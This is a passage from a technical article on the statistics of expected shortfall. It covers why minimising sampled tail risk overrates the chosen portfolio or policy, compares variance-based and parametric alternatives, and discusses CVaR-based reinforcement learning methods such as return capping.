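| Power-tail | 50 | 990–2,151 | 1,043–2,758 | 255–687 |
| Power-tail | 200 | 974–1,764 | 1,007–1,403 | 480–837 |
| Power-tail | 400 | 980–1,580 | 988–1,177 | 555–946 |

In the power-tail market, the highest sampled ES at each sample length is below the lowest true ES. All 150 investors therefore underestimated their risk, even those with 33 years of data.

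The exponential market produced the largest errors. In that market, Lim and colleagues also tested investors who knew the true expected returns and required a return of 40 basis points a month. With 50 months of data, the ES they perceived ranged from 1,053 to 4,957, while their true ES ranged from 2,736 to 10,610. Investors who minimised variance under the same conditions had a true ES between 2,721 and 2,992.

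The way the shocks enter probably explains these extreme results. Portfolio weights sum to one, so every portfolio bears the common loss in full. An optimiser can soften a shock month only by exploiting small fixed differences between the indices. Moving one unit of weight from the most volatile index to the first one improves every shock month by about 100 basis points, but adds ordinary monthly noise with a standard deviation of about 190 basis points. If the optimiser uses only the worst of 50 months, it will keep shifting weight this way until an ordinary month becomes just as bad in the sample. About 8% of 50-month histories contain no shock (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077), which would explain a sampled ES as low as 188.

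Lim and colleagues conclude that heavier tails make the problem worse. Both shock markets were harder than the normal one, but the errors were larger in the exponential market than in the power-tail market, which has the heavier tail. In the power-tail market, each index's shock is proportional to its own volatility, so an investor can reduce the shock by selling the most volatile index short. The experiment therefore changes both the weight of the tail and whether an investor can hedge it, and hedging seems to matter at least as much as tail weight.

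Errors in estimating expected returns can outweigh all of these effects. When investors in the normal market estimated those returns from 50 months of data and aimed for a return of 40 basis points, the true ES of their portfolios ranged from 490 to 2,150 if they minimised ES and from 470 to 2,210 if they minimised variance.

### Where ES improved faster

One result favours ES. In the power-tail market, minimising variance gave the lower range of true ES with 50 months of data, but minimising ES gave a much narrower range with 200 and 400 months. With more data, the worst outcome fell from 2,758 to 1,177 when minimising ES, but only from 2,151 to 1,580 when minimising variance.

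A likely reason is that sample variances are very noisy when tails are heavy. According to *The Decision Geometry of Covariance Estimation for the Global Minimum-Variance Portfolio* (2026), for tail exponents a between 2 and 4, the excess variance of the chosen portfolio shrinks only as T^(−2(a−2)/a). At a = 2.5 that is T^(−0.4), so eight times as much data reduces the excess to about 44%. With ES minimisation, the excess risk shrinks roughly as 1/T as long as the variance is finite, so the same increase in data would reduce it to an eighth. In the simulations, the worst excess over the lowest true ES in this market (974) fell to about a ninth when minimising ES and to about half when minimising variance. These figures are extremes of 50 runs, so their close agreement with the predicted rates is partly luck.

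The advantage disappeared when investors knew the true expected returns and aimed for a return of 40 basis points. With 400 months of data, true ES ranged from 1,110 to 1,179 for portfolios that minimised variance and from 1,112 to 1,299 for those that minimised ES. Lim and colleagues point out that 50 months is the realistic case, because risk managers rarely use data more than five years old.

In some heavy-tailed markets, ES and variance differ only in how noisy their estimates are. Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Efficient and Adaptive Estimation of Portfolio Weights with Spectral Risk Measures*, consider returns that are jointly normal apart from a random scale factor common to all assets, a family that includes the multivariate Student distribution. For a fixed expected return, the same portfolio then has the lowest true ES and the lowest variance. The two shock markets are outside this family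 because their shocks are one-sided. In those markets, the choice between ES and variance can also change which portfolio is truly best. In the exponential market, for example, the luckiest investors who minimised ES reached a true ES of 2,194, but no investor who minimised variance did.

### Testing options on the same cases

So far each row of data has been an independent draw from the conditions the team cares about. Real samples can depart from this. Some departures change only the noise, some reduce the effective T (the number of independent cases that would give the same accuracy), and some change the target, which is the true ES that the score approaches as data accumulate.

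Testing policies on the same cases, as with A and B, reduces the noise in comparisons but not in each score, and it doesn't change the target. The benefit depends on the correlation between the scores, which for tail scores is lower than the correlation between the losses. Suppose two policies have standard normal losses with a correlation of 0.75. Their average losses over a shared sample also have a correlation of 0.75, so a shared sample compares averages as precisely as separate samples four times as large. At α = 0.95, however, their sampled ES values have a correlation of only about 0.49, because a case among the worst 5% for one policy is often not among the worst 5% for the other. A shared sample therefore compares ES only as precisely as separate samples about twice as large.

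To estimate the ES of a mixture, a team must test every policy on the same cases, because ES depends on which losses occur together. If the team tests each policy separately and lines up the results in arbitrary order, it calculates ES as if the policies were independent, which is a different quantity. Two policies that both fail when the warehouse lights go out would then look like a good combination.

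Correlation between the options also limits how much mixing can reduce risk. The best mixture of 100 independent options, each with a standard deviation of 1, has a standard deviation of 0.1, but if every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the best mixture has a standard deviation of 0.71. For normal losses with equal means, correlation doesn't change the percentage error, so a 10% error adds about seven times as much risk as it would with independent options.

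### Counting similar cases

Suppose the warehouse team generates 1,000 test cases from 50 floor plans, with 20 small variations of each. The cases from one floor plan are near-duplicates, and if one of them goes badly, the others are more likely to. Let r be the correlation between the amounts by which two cases from the same floor plan exceed VaR, counting zero for a case that does not exceed it. With m variations per floor plan,

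effective T = T / (1 + (m − 1)r).

At r = 0.3 this gives an effective T of 1,000/6.7 ≈ 149. For standard normal losses at α = 0.95, the standard error of sampled ES is then 0.20, but a team that treats the 1,000 cases as independent would report 0.08. Adding variations can't raise the effective T above 50/0.3 ≈ 167, so the team needs more floor plans to reduce the error much.

Exact copies are the extreme case, with r = 1. Listing every case in a data set four times changes neither sampled ES nor the best mixture. If an investor has 100 options and 400 rows that are four copies of 100 distinct cases, the true N/T is 1 and sampled ES almost certainly has no minimum. Counting all 400 rows would give N/T = 0.25 and lead the investor to expect one.

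Repeating some floor plans more than others also changes what the score measures. If half of the 1,000 cases come from a single easy floor plan, the score applies to a warehouse company that makes half its deliveries there.

Dependence over time also reduces effective T. A blocked aisle can spoil several deliveries in a row, and the team learns less from five such deliveries than from five on different days. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* covers sequences in which dependence fades exponentially with time. Its bounds replace T with T/ln T, and a matching lower bound proves that no method can avoid this loss in the worst case. The exponent set by the tail does not change, and neither does the target if the team wants the long-run ES. If the team instead wants tomorrow's risk given a bad day today, it needs to estimate the tail of a different distribution.

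### Calm and turbulent periods

Financial returns show volatility clustering, in which large movements tend to follow large movements in either direction. Ciliberti and Mézard, in *Risk Minimization through Portfolio Replication*, extended the replica calculation to this case. In their model, returns are normal in each period, but all the assets share a volatility that changes over time, with correlations that fade very slowly. They calculated whether sampled ES has a minimum for each sequence of volatilities, averaged over many sequences, and looked for the ratio N/T at which the answer changes.

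Fluctuating volatility lowered the critical ratio for α below 1, so an investor needs more cases per option for a minimum to exist. For maximal loss (α = 1), the ratio appeared to stay at ½.

The exception follows from the geometric test for maximal loss, which depends only on whether all the points lie on one side of a plane through the origin. Doubling the volatility in one period doubles the distance of that period's point from the origin but cannot move it across such a plane. When α is below 1, distances matter because a calm case needs a large weight to balance a turbulent one, and the cap on weights in ES can rule out a weight that large.

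Shuffling the months would not change this result, because the formula depends only on which volatilities occur in the sample. The region with a solution therefore shrinks because volatility varies, whatever the order, and the same variation makes the overall distribution of returns heavy-tailed. Clustering does additional harm by making a short history unrepresentative, since five years of data may be almost entirely calm.

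### Cases unlike those in use

If the test cases differ systematically from the conditions of use, they measure the wrong risk, and collecting more of the same data will not correct this. More data does help when the team has missed a rare disaster only by chance, because a large enough sample would contain one.

*On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* bounds the damage in two ways. If small changes in a case cause only small changes in loss, the two values of ES differ by at most

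K × W / (1 − α),

where W is the Wasserstein distance between test conditions and conditions of use, and K is the most that the loss can change per unit of distance. At α = 0.975 the division by 0.025 multiplies any discrepancy by up to 40. If conditions of use raise losses by 0.1 on average, ES could rise by as much as 4, which would happen if the whole increase fell on the worst 2.5% of cases.

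The second bound covers unfamiliar cases that can be arbitrarily different from the tested ones. When losses have a finite p-th moment, with p between 1 and 2, it is proportional to d^((p−1)/p)/(1 − α). Here d is the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the two distributions. At p = 1.5, reducing d to an eighth only halves the bound, and the same paper proves that no better dependence on d is possible without stronger assumptions about the tail. For example, if one delivery in 1,000 takes place in a kind of building that the team never tested and causes a loss of 1,000, that alone adds about 40 to ES at α = 0.975.

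Heavy tails require more data, but shift also limits how much an investor can usefully collect. Extending the history from five years to 50 reduces the noise in the estimate, but Caccioli and colleagues note that older returns come from a different economic and regulatory environment, and that some of the companies did not yet exist. They also argue that investors should use weekly or monthly returns, because rebalancing a portfolio more often is impractical.

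## Would another risk measure or estimator avoid the problem?

Minimising sampled variance takes far less data than minimising sampled ES. With 100 equally good options, about 580 cases are enough to bring the true risk of the chosen mixture within 10% of the lowest possible, compared with 3,500 for ES at α = 0.975. The comparison is fair because the losses are independent and standard normal, so equal weights minimise both measures and true ES is proportional to the true standard deviation.

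### Variance and the mean

Finding the mixture with the lowest sampled variance is a regression problem. The investor starts from equal weights and can shift weight between options in N − 1 independent directions. Least squares finds the combination of shifts that cancels as much of the equal-weight loss as possible in the T sampled cases. In truth the shifts are unrelated to that loss, so every coefficient should be zero, and whatever the regression finds is noise. If the investor knows that the mean losses are zero, regression theory gives the average damage:

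true variance of the chosen mixture / lowest possible variance = (T − 1)/(T − N).

For large N and T this is 1/(1 − N/T). Its square root, 1/√(1 − N/T), is the error factor that Kondor and colleagues give for the standard deviation. The sampled variance is too low by a factor of 1 − N/T. With ten cases per option, the chosen mixture's standard deviation therefore looks 5% lower than the best possible but is actually 5% higher. For sampled ES, the corresponding figures were 30% and 28%.

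The error becomes infinite at N = T. With fewer cases than options, the investor has enough free weights to cancel the loss in every sampled case. The covariance matrix is then singular, because its rank cannot exceed T, and infinitely many mixtures have a sampled variance of zero. The choice among them is arbitrary, but as Kondor and Varga-Haszonits point out, the estimated risk cannot fall to minus infinity, because variance is never negative.

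At the other extreme is the sampled mean loss, or ES at α = 0, which runs away in every sample of continuous losses.

### Fitting a distribution first

So far "sampled ES" has meant the average of the worst recorded losses, which finance calls the historical estimate. A parametric estimate assumes that the losses follow a particular family of distributions, fits that family to the sample, and calculates ES from the fitted distribution. With the normal family, ES is again the mean loss plus φ times the standard deviation, where φ is 1.755 at α = 0.9. In the warehouse test, policy A had a mean loss of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 3.11, so its fitted ES is 9.5. Policy B had a mean loss of 4.6 and a standard deviation of 2.16, so its fitted ES is 8.4. The team would still deploy B, but the gap between the policies is 1.1, compared with 3 under the historical estimates of 11 and 8.

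Fitting makes better use of the data because every case helps to determine the mean and the standard deviation, not just the worst few. It does not guarantee a minimum. Fitted ES still runs away if some shift of weight has an estimated gain of more than φ standard deviations. Among equally good options, chance differences between the sampled means make the highest squared ratio of gain to standard deviation about N/T, and the underestimated variance inflates this to (N/T)/(1 − N/T). Setting the result equal to φ² gives the critical ratio that Varga-Haszonits and Kondor derived by the replica method:

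N/T = φ²/(1 + φ²).

At α = 0.975, φ is 2.338 and the critical ratio is about 0.845, compared with 0.5 for historical ES. Varga-Haszonits and Kondor also checked the formula by simulation at φ = 2, where it gives a critical ratio of 0.8. The share of samples with a minimum dropped around that ratio, and the drop became steeper as they raised the number of options from 64 to 512.

Below the boundary, they found that the squared error factor averages r/(r − N/T), where r is the critical ratio. For 100 options at α = 0.975, the data requirement follows directly:

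- A 10% error means a squared factor of 1.1² = 1.21. Then N/T = 0.845 × (1 − 1/1.21) ≈ 0.147, so T ≈ 682.
- A 5% error means a squared factor of 1.05² = 1.1025. Then N/T = 0.845 × (1 − 1/1.1025) ≈ 0.0786, so T ≈ 1,272.

Parametric VaR has the same formulas, with the normal quantile in place of φ. That quantile is 2.326 at α = 0.99, and φ is 2.338 for ES at α = 0.975, so an investor who fits a normal distribution gets almost the same mixture from either measure.

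| Score minimised | Critical ratio N/T | Cases for 10% error, N = 100 | Cases for 5% error, N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled variance | 1 | 576 | 1,076 |
| Normal-fitted ES, α = 0.975 | 0.845 | 682 | 1,272 |
| Normal-fitted VaR, α = 0.99 | 0.844 | 683 | 1,274 |
| Historical ES, α = 0.975 | 0.5 | 3,500 | 7,200 |
| Sampled mean | 0 | no number is enough | no number is enough |

Fitted ES also has a large advantage in small problems. With ten options and 20 cases, historical ES at α = 0.975 has no minimum in 32% of samples. Fitted ES does so in about 0.2% of samples, based on Hotelling's exact distribution for normal samples.

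Fitted ES is more stable because the fitted distribution includes outcomes that were not in the sample, as the two-asset example with no minimum shows. Asset 1 lost 3 in both cases, and asset 2 lost 1 and then 2. Moving one unit of weight from asset 1 to asset 2 therefore gained 2 and then 1, an average of 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.71. The ratio of the average to the standard deviation is 2.12, which is less than φ, so fitted ES does have a minimum. Asset 1 never did better in the sample, but the fitted normal distribution gives it a 1.7% chance of doing better next time.

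Minimising fitted ES also puts all the money in asset 1, whose two identical losses make it look riskless, with an ES of 3 against 3.15 for asset 2. Yet asset 1 lost more than asset 2 both times. So fitted ES does not satisfy monotonicity on the sample, even though ES itself is coherent.

Without a fitted distribution, VaR is less stable than ES. At α = 0.9 with 20 cases, sampled VaR excludes the two worst losses, so it has no minimum whenever some shift of weight between options reduces the loss in all of the other 18. With ten options, the chance that such a shift exists for a given set of 18 cases is 50%. The overall chance is higher because any two of the 20 cases can be the ones excluded.

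Caccioli and colleagues consider the gain from parametric estimation far too small to make portfolio optimisation reliable, even though they tested it under the most favourable conditions, fitting a normal distribution to normal data. Investors need 13 years to collect 682 weekly returns and 57 years to collect 682 monthly ones. The conclusion is therefore reasonable for large portfolios with infrequent data, but a team that can generate test cases easily would find a fivefold reduction in the number of cases needed very useful.

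### Is the downside focus to blame?

Kondor and Varga-Haszonits had traced the runaway to the axioms of coherence. In his 2014 note on ES, Kondor observed that parametric VaR has the same instability, and argued instead that the runaway occurs because these measures depend only on the downside. He remarked that investors are not supposed to worry about big wins, but perhaps they should.

He was right that coherence is not essential, but a focus on the downside is neither necessary nor sufficient for the problem. The mean counts gains and losses alike, yet optimisation can improve it without limit in every sample. The semi-deviation, which measures how far results fall below their average, counts only the downside and always has a lower limit because it cannot be negative. Varga-Haszonits and Kondor studied the semi-deviation minus the expected return, which has no minimum beyond a critical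 ratio (1/3 when they fit a normal distribution).

Under the unstable measures, gains can offset losses without limit. If a shift of weight has a negative score, doubling the shift doubles the apparent benefit. Variance and mean absolute deviation (the average distance from the mean) never give a negative score. Kondor and colleagues found that mean absolute deviation is more sensitive to noise than variance, but it always has a minimum below its own critical ratio. Adding the mean loss to the variance is also safe when T is well above N, because the variance grows with the square of a position's size, while the expected gain grows only in proportion to it. However, this sum violates monotonicity and positive homogeneity, as the two controllers illustrated.

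### When the losses are not normal

A parametric estimate is only as good as the family it assumes. Consider three bets:

- The first loses 1 or gains 1 with equal probability.
- The second gains 1/7 with probability 0.98 and loses 7 with probability 0.02.
- The third loses 1/7 with probability 0.98 and gains 7 with probability 0.02.

All three have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so a normal fit gives each an ES of 2.34 at α = 0.975, however much data the investor collects. Their true ES values are 1, 5.57 and 0.14. Ranking them by variance would not separate them either. Historical ES would rank them correctly with enough cases.

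Symmetric heavy tails do less harm. For a Student loss with three degrees of freedom, the ES estimate from a normal fit converges to about 20% below the true value at α = 0.975 and 34% below it at α = 0.99. The estimate is wrong even with unlimited data, but the chosen portfolio may still be right, because minimising ES and minimising variance give the same portfolio in a multivariate Student market for a given expected return. An investor in that market could choose weights by variance and estimate the resulting ES separately, but when losses are asymmetric, the weights can be wrong too.

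Varga-Haszonits and Kondor warn that assuming a distribution can give an illusory gain in the stability of estimates. One could fit a heavy-tailed family instead, but Caccioli and colleagues consider that as uncertain as estimating the tail directly. Fitting also doesn't reveal a disaster that is missing from the sample. When the 20 cases don't include policy B's one-in-fifty crash, the policy's fitted ES is 8.4, but its true ES is 26.6.

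### Robustness against optimisation

One well-known result favours ES over VaR. Many earlier studies asked how much a measure changes when the distribution of a given position changes slightly, and some concluded that VaR is more robust. Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2018), in *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*, object that investors choose positions that score well on whichever measure the regulator adopts, so the two measures are applied to different positions.

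Their definition takes this into account:

1. The investor believes that the risk follows a model X, and chooses the position g that minimises ρ(g(X)) among the permitted ones.
2. The true risk is Z, which is close to X but not identical. The investor's actual risk is ρ(g(Z)), with g still chosen for X.
3. The measure ρ is robust against optimisation at X if, for at least one optimal g, ρ(g(Z)) approaches ρ(g(X)) as Z approaches X.

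The difference ρ(g(Z)) − ρ(g(X)) is the true risk of the chosen position minus its perceived risk. Embrechts and colleagues call it the solvency gap. It corresponds to the optimism gap, except that the perceived risk comes from an assumed model instead of a sample.

In one of their examples, the investor believes that a loss X has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 and decides how much of it to bear in each outcome, from nothing to all of it. Bearing a unit of loss earns more in worse outcomes, in proportion to x, the size of the total loss, and the investor must earn at least 1 in total. (Bearing everything would earn 2.)

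VaR at α = 0.99 does not depend on how large the losses are in the worst 1% of outcomes, which are those with a loss above 4.605. The investor who minimises it therefore bears the whole loss in those outcomes, where the pay is best, and never more than 0.772 in the others, so the perceived VaR is 0.772. If the true mean is 1/0.999, about 0.1% higher than assumed, losses above 4.605 have a probability of 1.005%. Because this exceeds 1%, the VaR of the same position jumps to 4.61. Bearing the entire loss in every outcome would give the same VaR, so optimising brings no benefit.

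An investor who minimises ES at α = 0.975 loses at most about 1.15 in practically every outcome. The true ES stays within about 0.5% of its perceived value even if the exponential parameter is wrong by 50% in either direction. The position that minimises VaR has an ES of 2.7 when the model is exactly right.

More data does not solve the problem for the VaR investor. Embrechts and colleagues estimated the parameter from simulated samples of up to 200 losses, 10,000 times for each sample size. The average squared gap between true and perceived risk shrank with more data for ES but not for VaR. The VaR gap persists because about half of all samples underestimate the mean loss, and any underestimate, however small, causes the jump.

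Their theorems extend beyond this example to any problem in which positions lie between fixed limits and must satisfy a budget constraint, provided the model has a continuous distribution and meets some mild conditions. Optimising VaR is never robust in these problems, because every optimal position has a jump in its losses exactly at the confidence level. Optimising ES is robust, and so is optimising either of two broad classes of convex measures, under which diversification never increases measured risk. For unbounded losses, these robustness results require a notion of closeness that controls the size of extreme losses as well as their probability. Embrechts and colleagues acknowledge that if the mean may be infinite, minimising ES can be as problematic as minimising VaR.

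In *Goodhart's Law and Risk Optimization*, Wang (2021) calls optimising VaR "too greedy" because it always ignores the tail and relies on the model getting the tail's probability right. His example is the bank UBS, whose risk systems treated top-rated packages of debt as almost riskless although they paid a premium. UBS increased its holdings of them more than tenfold between February 2006 and September 2007. The case fits the pattern of treating payment for bearing the risk of a rare large loss as free income, though it does not establish that minimising VaR was the cause.

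### Small errors and large problems

ES can be robust in this sense and still have no minimum on a sample, because the two results concern different kinds of error. Embrechts and colleagues keep the problem fixed while the model approaches the true distribution, whereas the work on critical ratios increases the number of options along with the number of cases. If the number of options stays at 100, adding cases brings the error of historical ES towards zero, as robustness suggests. But at α = 0.975 the error is 28% both with 100 options and 1,000 cases and with 1,000 options and 10,000 cases. In the larger problem, the investor knows more about each option but has ten times as many weights to set, so the sample is not close to the true distribution in the sense the theorems require.

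The theorems also exclude the conditions for a runaway, because their main setting limits position sizes and their model has a smooth density, whereas a raw sample consists of separate points. Under their definition, a measure is not robust if no optimal position exists, so ES also fails whenever it has no minimum. Embrechts and colleagues add that robustness is necessary but not sufficient for a good measure, because it guarantees that the gap eventually closes but does not limit its size for a given model error.

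A regulator deciding whether banks should report VaR or ES can therefore rely on the robustness result, since the main danger is that banks hide large losses just beyond the confidence level. The same reasoning applies to a team choosing from a fixed menu of policies. VaR at α = 0.95 would not reflect a one-in-1,000 disaster even with unlimited data, whereas every policy's sampled ES will reflect it once the sample is large enough.

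An investor deciding whether 1,000 cases are enough to set 100 weights needs the critical ratios instead. If losses are normal, fitting a normal distribution would reduce the error from 28% to about 6.5%. It is the better choice if losses are roughly symmetric, but not if some options have small, steady gains and rare, large losses.

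## Does the same thing happen to learned policies?

The same thing happens only partly to learned policies. A learner that picks policies by sampled ES will overrate the policy it picks, as the warehouse team did with its menu. But estimated risk falls without limit only if a policy can set its own stakes, as a trading program can.

In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error to earn reward. A trajectory is one complete run, such as a delivery from shelf to door, and its loss is its total reward with the sign reversed. The number of trajectories corresponds to T. Finding a counterpart to N is harder, because a neural network has infinitely many possible settings. The relevant quantity is the number of different patterns of loss those settings can produce on the T trajectories, which we can call the richness of the policy class.

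### Randomising gives no leverage

The runaway theorem assumes that weights can be negative and of any size, and that losses grow in proportion to the weights. The usual way to combine two policies meets neither condition. If a team tosses a coin before each delivery to decide whether A or B runs it, the weights are probabilities, and no loss can be lower than both A's and B's.

Randomising between the two policies cannot even improve on the better one. If A runs with probability p, the expression that Rockafellar and Uryasev minimise becomes p times A's expression plus (1 − p) times B's, with one cutoff for both. The minimum of a sum is at least the sum of the separate minima, so the ES of the randomised policy is at least the weighted average of the two ES values, as Lee, Park and Shin (2020) point out in *Learning Bounds for Risk-sensitive Learning*. At α = 0.95, A's sampled ES over the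 20 cases is 12 and B's is 9. If a fair coin chooses the policy, each of the 40 losses has probability 1/40, and the worst 5% are the losses of 12 and 10. The ES is then 11, which is above both the average of 10.5 and B's 9.

Bounded rewards rule out a runaway for any policy class. If a run has 100 steps and each step earns at most 1, no loss or average of losses can be below −100.

### Policies that set stakes

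In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) train policies on a betting game. The agent starts with 16 tokens and plays six rounds. In each round it bets a share of its tokens, from none to all in steps of an eighth, and wins with probability 0.8. It cannot lose more than 16 tokens or gain more than 1,008, so ES has a minimum.

Without a limit on stakes, the runaway happens again. For a single bet of s tokens at α = 0.8, the worst 20% of outcomes are exactly the lost bets, so the true ES is s and the best stake is zero. In a sample of 20 rounds, the tail is the worst four. If k ≤ 4 of the bets lost, the sampled ES is s(k − 2)/2, which is negative when k is 0 or 1. This happens in about 7% of samples. In those samples, the sampled ES keeps falling as s rises, although the true ES rises by one token for every token staked.

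Betting s tokens is equivalent to putting weight s on a one-token bet and weight 1 − s on a policy that never bets. Any stake above one token therefore puts negative weight on the safe policy, just as borrowing puts negative weight on a safe asset. Capping the stake at 16 tokens stops it from growing without limit, but the learner still stakes all 16 in the same 7% of samples. Its sampled ES is then −8 or −16, while its true ES is 16.

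A class of trading policies with no position limits can include every fixed portfolio of 100 assets. If it does, sampled ES has no minimum over the class whenever it has none over the fixed portfolios. Letting the policies react to market conditions only adds more ways to produce an apparent riskless gain.

### Dominance by memorising

The optimizer's curse needs neither negative weights nor unlimited stakes, and a rich enough policy class can produce spurious dominance almost every time.

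Suppose there are two equally good routes through the warehouse. In each case their losses are independent standard normal draws, and nothing the robot can sense beforehand indicates which will be lower. The team trains a network on T recorded cases in a simulator that can replay both routes. The network is large enough to recognise every case, so it can learn to take whichever route did better in each one.

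On the sample, this policy never does worse than either route, and it does strictly better than each in about half the cases. At α = 0.95 its in-sample ES is about 1.08. On new cases its choice of route is no better than a guess, so its true ES is 2.06. More data does not help as long as the network can recognise every case. With two fixed policies, by contrast, the probability that one dominates the other in all 20 cases by chance is about two in a million.

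### A bound for a whole class

Lee and colleagues prove a bound that accounts for this richness. If every loss lies between 0 and M, then with probability at least 1 − δ the sampled ES of every policy in the class differs from its true ES by at most

1/(1 − α) × [ 2𝓡 + M(2 + √ln(2/δ))/√T ].

The bound holds for all the policies at once, so it also holds for whichever one the learner picks. The true ES of the policy with the lowest sampled ES is therefore at most twice the bound above the lowest true ES in the class.

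- The factor 1/(1 − α) is there because ES divides each excess over the cutoff by the tail share. At α = 0.95 an error in an excess counts 20 times.
- 𝓡 is the Rademacher average, which measures richness. Toss a coin for each case, then look for the policy whose losses are highest where the coin showed heads and lowest where it showed tails. 𝓡 is the average success of this search, per case. It is zero for a single policy and at most M√(2 ln N/T) for a menu of N. For the network that recognises every case, it stays at about 0.56 standard deviations however large T is.
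- M is the largest possible loss, which limits how far a single unseen case could move the score.
- The term √ln(2/δ) is the price of more confidence, and it is low. Going from 95% to 99.9% raises it from 1.9 to 2.8.
- √T is the usual rate at which averages settle down.

The bound is very loose. For 100 policies, 1,000 trajectories, α = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, it is 6.3M, although no ES can exceed M. It falls below M only at about 40,000 trajectories and reaches 0.1M at about four million. For a finite menu, the team can get a tighter bound from Pariente and Indelman's one-sided result, which has the tail share under the square root. Applied to each of the 100 policies with δ/100, it gives 0.93M at 1,000 trajectories and 0.1M at 87,000. Lee and colleagues' bound is useful mainly for infinite classes, where δ can't be divided by the number of policies. The bound in *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional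 Value at Risk* also suits learned policies, because it shrinks with the sampled ES, which training lowers.

Soma and Yoshida (2020), in *Statistical Learning with Conditional Value at Risk*, avoid measuring richness by restricting how the learner uses its data. They assume that losses lie between 0 and 1 and are convex in the parameters. Their algorithm takes one gradient step per case and never returns to a case, so it has no chance to memorise. On average, the true ES of its result exceeds the best possible by at most

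√(G² + α²)/(1 − α) × √(D² + 1)/√T,

provided the first factor is at least 1. Here G is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the parameters, and D is the greatest distance between two permitted settings. The number of parameters does not appear. With G = D = 1 and α = 0.95, the bound reaches 0.1 after about 152,000 cases. If D is infinite, as it is for portfolio weights without limits, the guarantee disappears. Neural networks do not meet the convexity condition either, and the guarantee Soma and Yoshida prove for non-convex losses is weaker.

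Both bounds imply that the data needed grows as 1/(1 − α)². *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) finds the same growth for policies that apply ES afresh at every step, and shows that this is the correct dependence on α. Moving from α = 0.9 to 0.99 therefore takes about 100 times as much data in the worst case.

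Lee and colleagues also ran an experiment that suggests real overfitting. Ten times, they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 to minimise the ES of its losses within batches of 100 images. After about 40 passes through the data, the classifier began to do worse than one trained on the average loss. Training on the average loss plus a multiple of the standard deviation gave similar or better test results at the best point in training, and much steadier ones. A classifier takes no actions, so this is only indirect evidence about policies, but it fits the finding for portfolios that variance is easier to minimise from a sample than ES.

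### Learning from two runs in twenty

A common way to train a policy on tail risk is to estimate the gradient of its ES, meaning how ES changes as the parameters change, and take a small step downhill. The estimate is

1/((1 − α)T) × Σ (Lᵢ − VaR)⁺ × Sᵢ,

where Sᵢ is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make the actions in trajectory i more likely. Only trajectories with losses above VaR count. If policy A's 20 cases were one training batch at α = 0.9, the step would depend on just two of them, the losses of 12 and 10, with excesses of 5 and 3 over the VaR of 7. The policy would become less likely to repeat what it did in those two runs, and the other 18 would have no effect.

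*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization (2026)* calls (1 − α)T the effective sample size. At α = 0.95, 1,000 trajectories have an effective sample size of 50. Mead and colleagues describe two further problems, which are worst early in training. The method ignores runs that went well because the policy did something clever, which researchers call blindness to success. If all the runs in the tail are equally bad, their excesses are zero and so is the gradient.

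Return capping addresses both problems. Mead and colleagues raise losses below a cutoff c to c and train on the average of all the runs, instead of discarding the runs below the cutoff. The average of max(L, c) equals c + E[(L − c)⁺]. With c fixed at the best policy's VaR, minimising this average is the same as minimising Rockafellar and Uryasev's expression at that cutoff, so the optimum is the same. The best policy's VaR is unknown, so the algorithm moves c part of the way towards the current policy's sampled VaR after each update.

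Mead and colleagues tested the method in a maze where the short route passes a guard who is present 20% of the time and then imposes a random penalty averaging 32. At α = 0.95, the best policy takes the long way round. Training found this policy in all six runs with return capping, in two of six with a version of PPO (a standard training algorithm) that used only the worst trajectories, and in none of six with the plain gradient. If capping and the PPO version were equally reliable, a split at least this favourable to capping would occur about 3% of the time. In a simpler maze, the PPO version always succeeded but took about twice as many steps. The results in both mazes depended heavily on the lowest value allowed for the cap on returns. When this minimum was too high, the policy learned the short route and never discovered the long one.

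Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, add a gradient based on VaR estimates to the usual one. ES is the average of the VaRs in the tail, and a recursion from one step to the next can estimate those VaRs from every trajectory. They updated the policy after every 20 trajectories and trained each method ten times. In their maze, at α = 0.9, the plain gradient learned nothing useful. Return capping earned high rewards but did not find the long route in every run, while the new method quickly settled on it. In a simulated moon landing with random rewards on the right-hand side, at α = 0.8, only the new method landed on the left nearly every time. Luo and Delage warn that their results for return capping may differ from those of Mead and colleagues, who trained it with a different algorithm.

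A third method makes the score of a fixed policy more accurate. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) assumes a simulator that can restart from any situation. A pilot sample shows which situations contribute most to the uncertainty in ES, and the remaining samples go mainly to those. On CliffWalking, a small test problem in which an agent walks beside a drop, this cut the mean squared error by 76% compared with the same amount of simulation spent on complete runs, and by 41% compared with sampling situations according to how often the policy visits them. A 76% cut roughly halves the standard error, so if every policy on a menu received the same treatment, the optimism gap would roughly halve too. The method's weakness is that the pilot may miss a rare disaster and so assign too few samples to the situation that causes it.

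Methods that draw new trajectories for every update are less exposed to spurious dominance than an investor with one fixed history. A lucky batch distorts one update, but the next batch is drawn independently, so luck appears mostly as noise. However, if a policy causes a disaster once in 1,000 runs and each update uses 20 trajectories, the disaster will appear in only about one update in 50. And if the team saves many versions of the policy and keeps the one with the lowest sampled ES, it is again choosing from a menu, with the usual optimism gap.

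### Policies learned from old records

Sometimes the team cannot run new policies and must learn from a log of past decisions. The log records what happened after each decision, but not what would have happened if people had chosen differently.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, describe the two main ways to evaluate a new policy from such a log. If the past decisions were random with known probabilities, the team can keep only the cases where the logged decision matches the new policy's, and weight each by the inverse of its probability. On a separate test set, this gives an unbiased estimate of the average outcome, but it can discard most of the data. If the log contains 1,000 decisions, each drawn at random from ten equally likely options, a deterministic policy matches about 100 of them, and at α = 0.95 only about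 five of those belong in the tail. For runs of ten decisions with two equally likely options each, a policy matches a whole logged run with probability 1/1,024. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) notes that most of these techniques have traditionally focused on expected outcomes, although finite-sample bounds that cover ES exist.

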